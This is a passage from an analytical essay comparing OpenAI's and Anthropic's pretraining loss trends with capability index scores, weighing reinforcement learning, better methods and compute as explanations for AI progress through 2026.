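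This comparison supports gw's account. Anthropic's pretraining never stalled, and its curve bent less than OpenAI's, as we would expect if much of OpenAI's acceleration came from catching up. But catching up can't explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. Larger models, better methods and AI assistance all remain possible explanations. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP is some evidence for better methods. However, the largest models may be exceptions, and the lowest point on the curve is Anthropic's most capable internal system.

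### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki had proposed using loss as a limit on AI development. Kaplan's main argument against this is that loss leaves out too much. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, as Faisal reports.

| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

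The losses of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by only 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. The gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, mentioned earlier, follows the same pattern. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable. The scores don't depend much on Anthropic's choices, since the public ECI values for all four OpenAI models are within two points of them. Lorica attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

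Measuring returns with a single input or output can be very misleading for these models. Between May 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI shifted its additional effort to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Pretraining loss alone would have suggested that returns had vanished, while comparing the ECI with pretraining compute alone would have suggested enormous returns. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size, almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

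Kaplan thinks loss sets a lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit, because a good base model is useful whatever happens next and reinforcement learning can add any amount of capability on top.

Ivanov tried to measure how much reasoning models improve beyond what their base model's loss explains. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from the base model's loss and the release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so changes in loss left about half of their progress (52%) unexplained.

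Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading closed models. One reason for doubt is that open developers can train on the output of stronger models, which makes progress after pretraining cheaper for them. The half that doesn't appear in the loss also costs money, because it includes the effect of everything companies spend on reinforcement learning and longer answers.

### Why the indexes didn't bend in 2026

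Kaplan's examples explain how ability can rise while loss stays flat. The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall several times faster but the trends in the ECI and the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar measure, did not change. GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher on the ECI than GPT-4o, with a loss about 0.03 lower. At that rate, the fall in loss to 0.76 would have raised the ECI by about 50 points, far more than the ECI trend rose in the same time.

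Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich proposed an explanation in a METR note of December 5, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well their base model predicts text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. The balance between the two varied over time in OpenAI's models, and both indexes let each model use the number of tokens that works best for it. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports, and presents this one as a possible explanation.

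As a hypothetical example, suppose the ECI rises by 15 points every year. In 2025, better use of tokens supplies 13 of those points and better base models supply 2. In 2026, better use of tokens supplies 5 and better base models supply 10. The trend in loss would change sharply between the two years, even though the ECI kept rising at the same rate.

If that is what happened, tests that give every model the same small number of tokens should show little acceleration in 2024 and clear acceleration in 2026. WeirdML comes closest to such a test, although it limits attempts instead of tokens. It showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. But Epoch AI's analysis dates from April 2026, before most of the new base models came out, so the second prediction remains open.

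The hypothesis would also make the straight line in the ECI less reassuring. Steady overall progress could come from one input taking over as another runs low, as in the stack of S-curves Ord describes. OpenAI would then need another improvement in base models or another new source of gains to keep the line straight.

### A stall that resembled a plateau

A flat curve over time can mean that a method has reached its limit or that a company has stopped trying to advance it, and telling which requires a record of inputs. By December 2025, OpenAI's loss chart had been flat for almost three years. Someone with access to it could have concluded that pretraining was exhausted, but the models of 2026 showed otherwise. Raschka had argued all along that pretraining was merely less exciting than reinforcement learning, which had most of the attention.

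The capability indexes rose faster after 2024 than before and showed no slowdown by the summer of 2026. This rules out a general stall in deep learning progress in these years, at least for programming and mathematics. Returns per doubling of inputs may still have fallen, since the inputs may have grown even faster.

One calculation supports the sceptics. With an irreducible loss of 0.5, the improvement from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76 corresponds to about a 19-fold increase in effective compute. Growth of 12-fold a year over the three and a half years between them would have increased effective compute about 6,000-fold. Assuming an irreducible loss of 0.65 raises the estimate only to about 260-fold. OpenAI may have used most of its gains to make base models smaller and cheaper to run, and to do reinforcement learning. The tokenizer may also hide some of the improvement. But lower returns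 to pretraining than the Chinchilla curve predicts would produce the same losses.

We would need the training compute of each base model to decide between these explanations, as in the plot of loss against FLOP that Raschka asked for. Suppose again that the floor is 0.5, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 requires 16 times as much effective compute. If OpenAI used 16 times as much training compute, compute explains the whole fall. If it used four times as much, better methods account for the other factor of four. If it used a hundred times as much, each doubling achieved less than the curve predicts, and returns really are falling.

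For the indexes, we would also need the compute for reinforcement learning and the number of tokens each model used on the tests. For research productivity, we would need experiment compute and the amount of useful work AI agents did. OpenAI and Anthropic have most of these figures but publish few of them.

The next base models will provide some evidence even without such data. At the pace of 2026, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in about five months. The same drop would take about ten months with a floor of 0.5 and effective compute growing 12-fold a year, and more than three years at the pace before 2026. If it takes about ten months, that would suggest OpenAI had been working through a backlog.

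Companies may also create better experiments by deliberately slowing down. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks. That delay is too short to show up in any of these trends. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. A long enough wait would hold back AI labour while chips and staff kept growing, a separation of inputs not found in the historical record.
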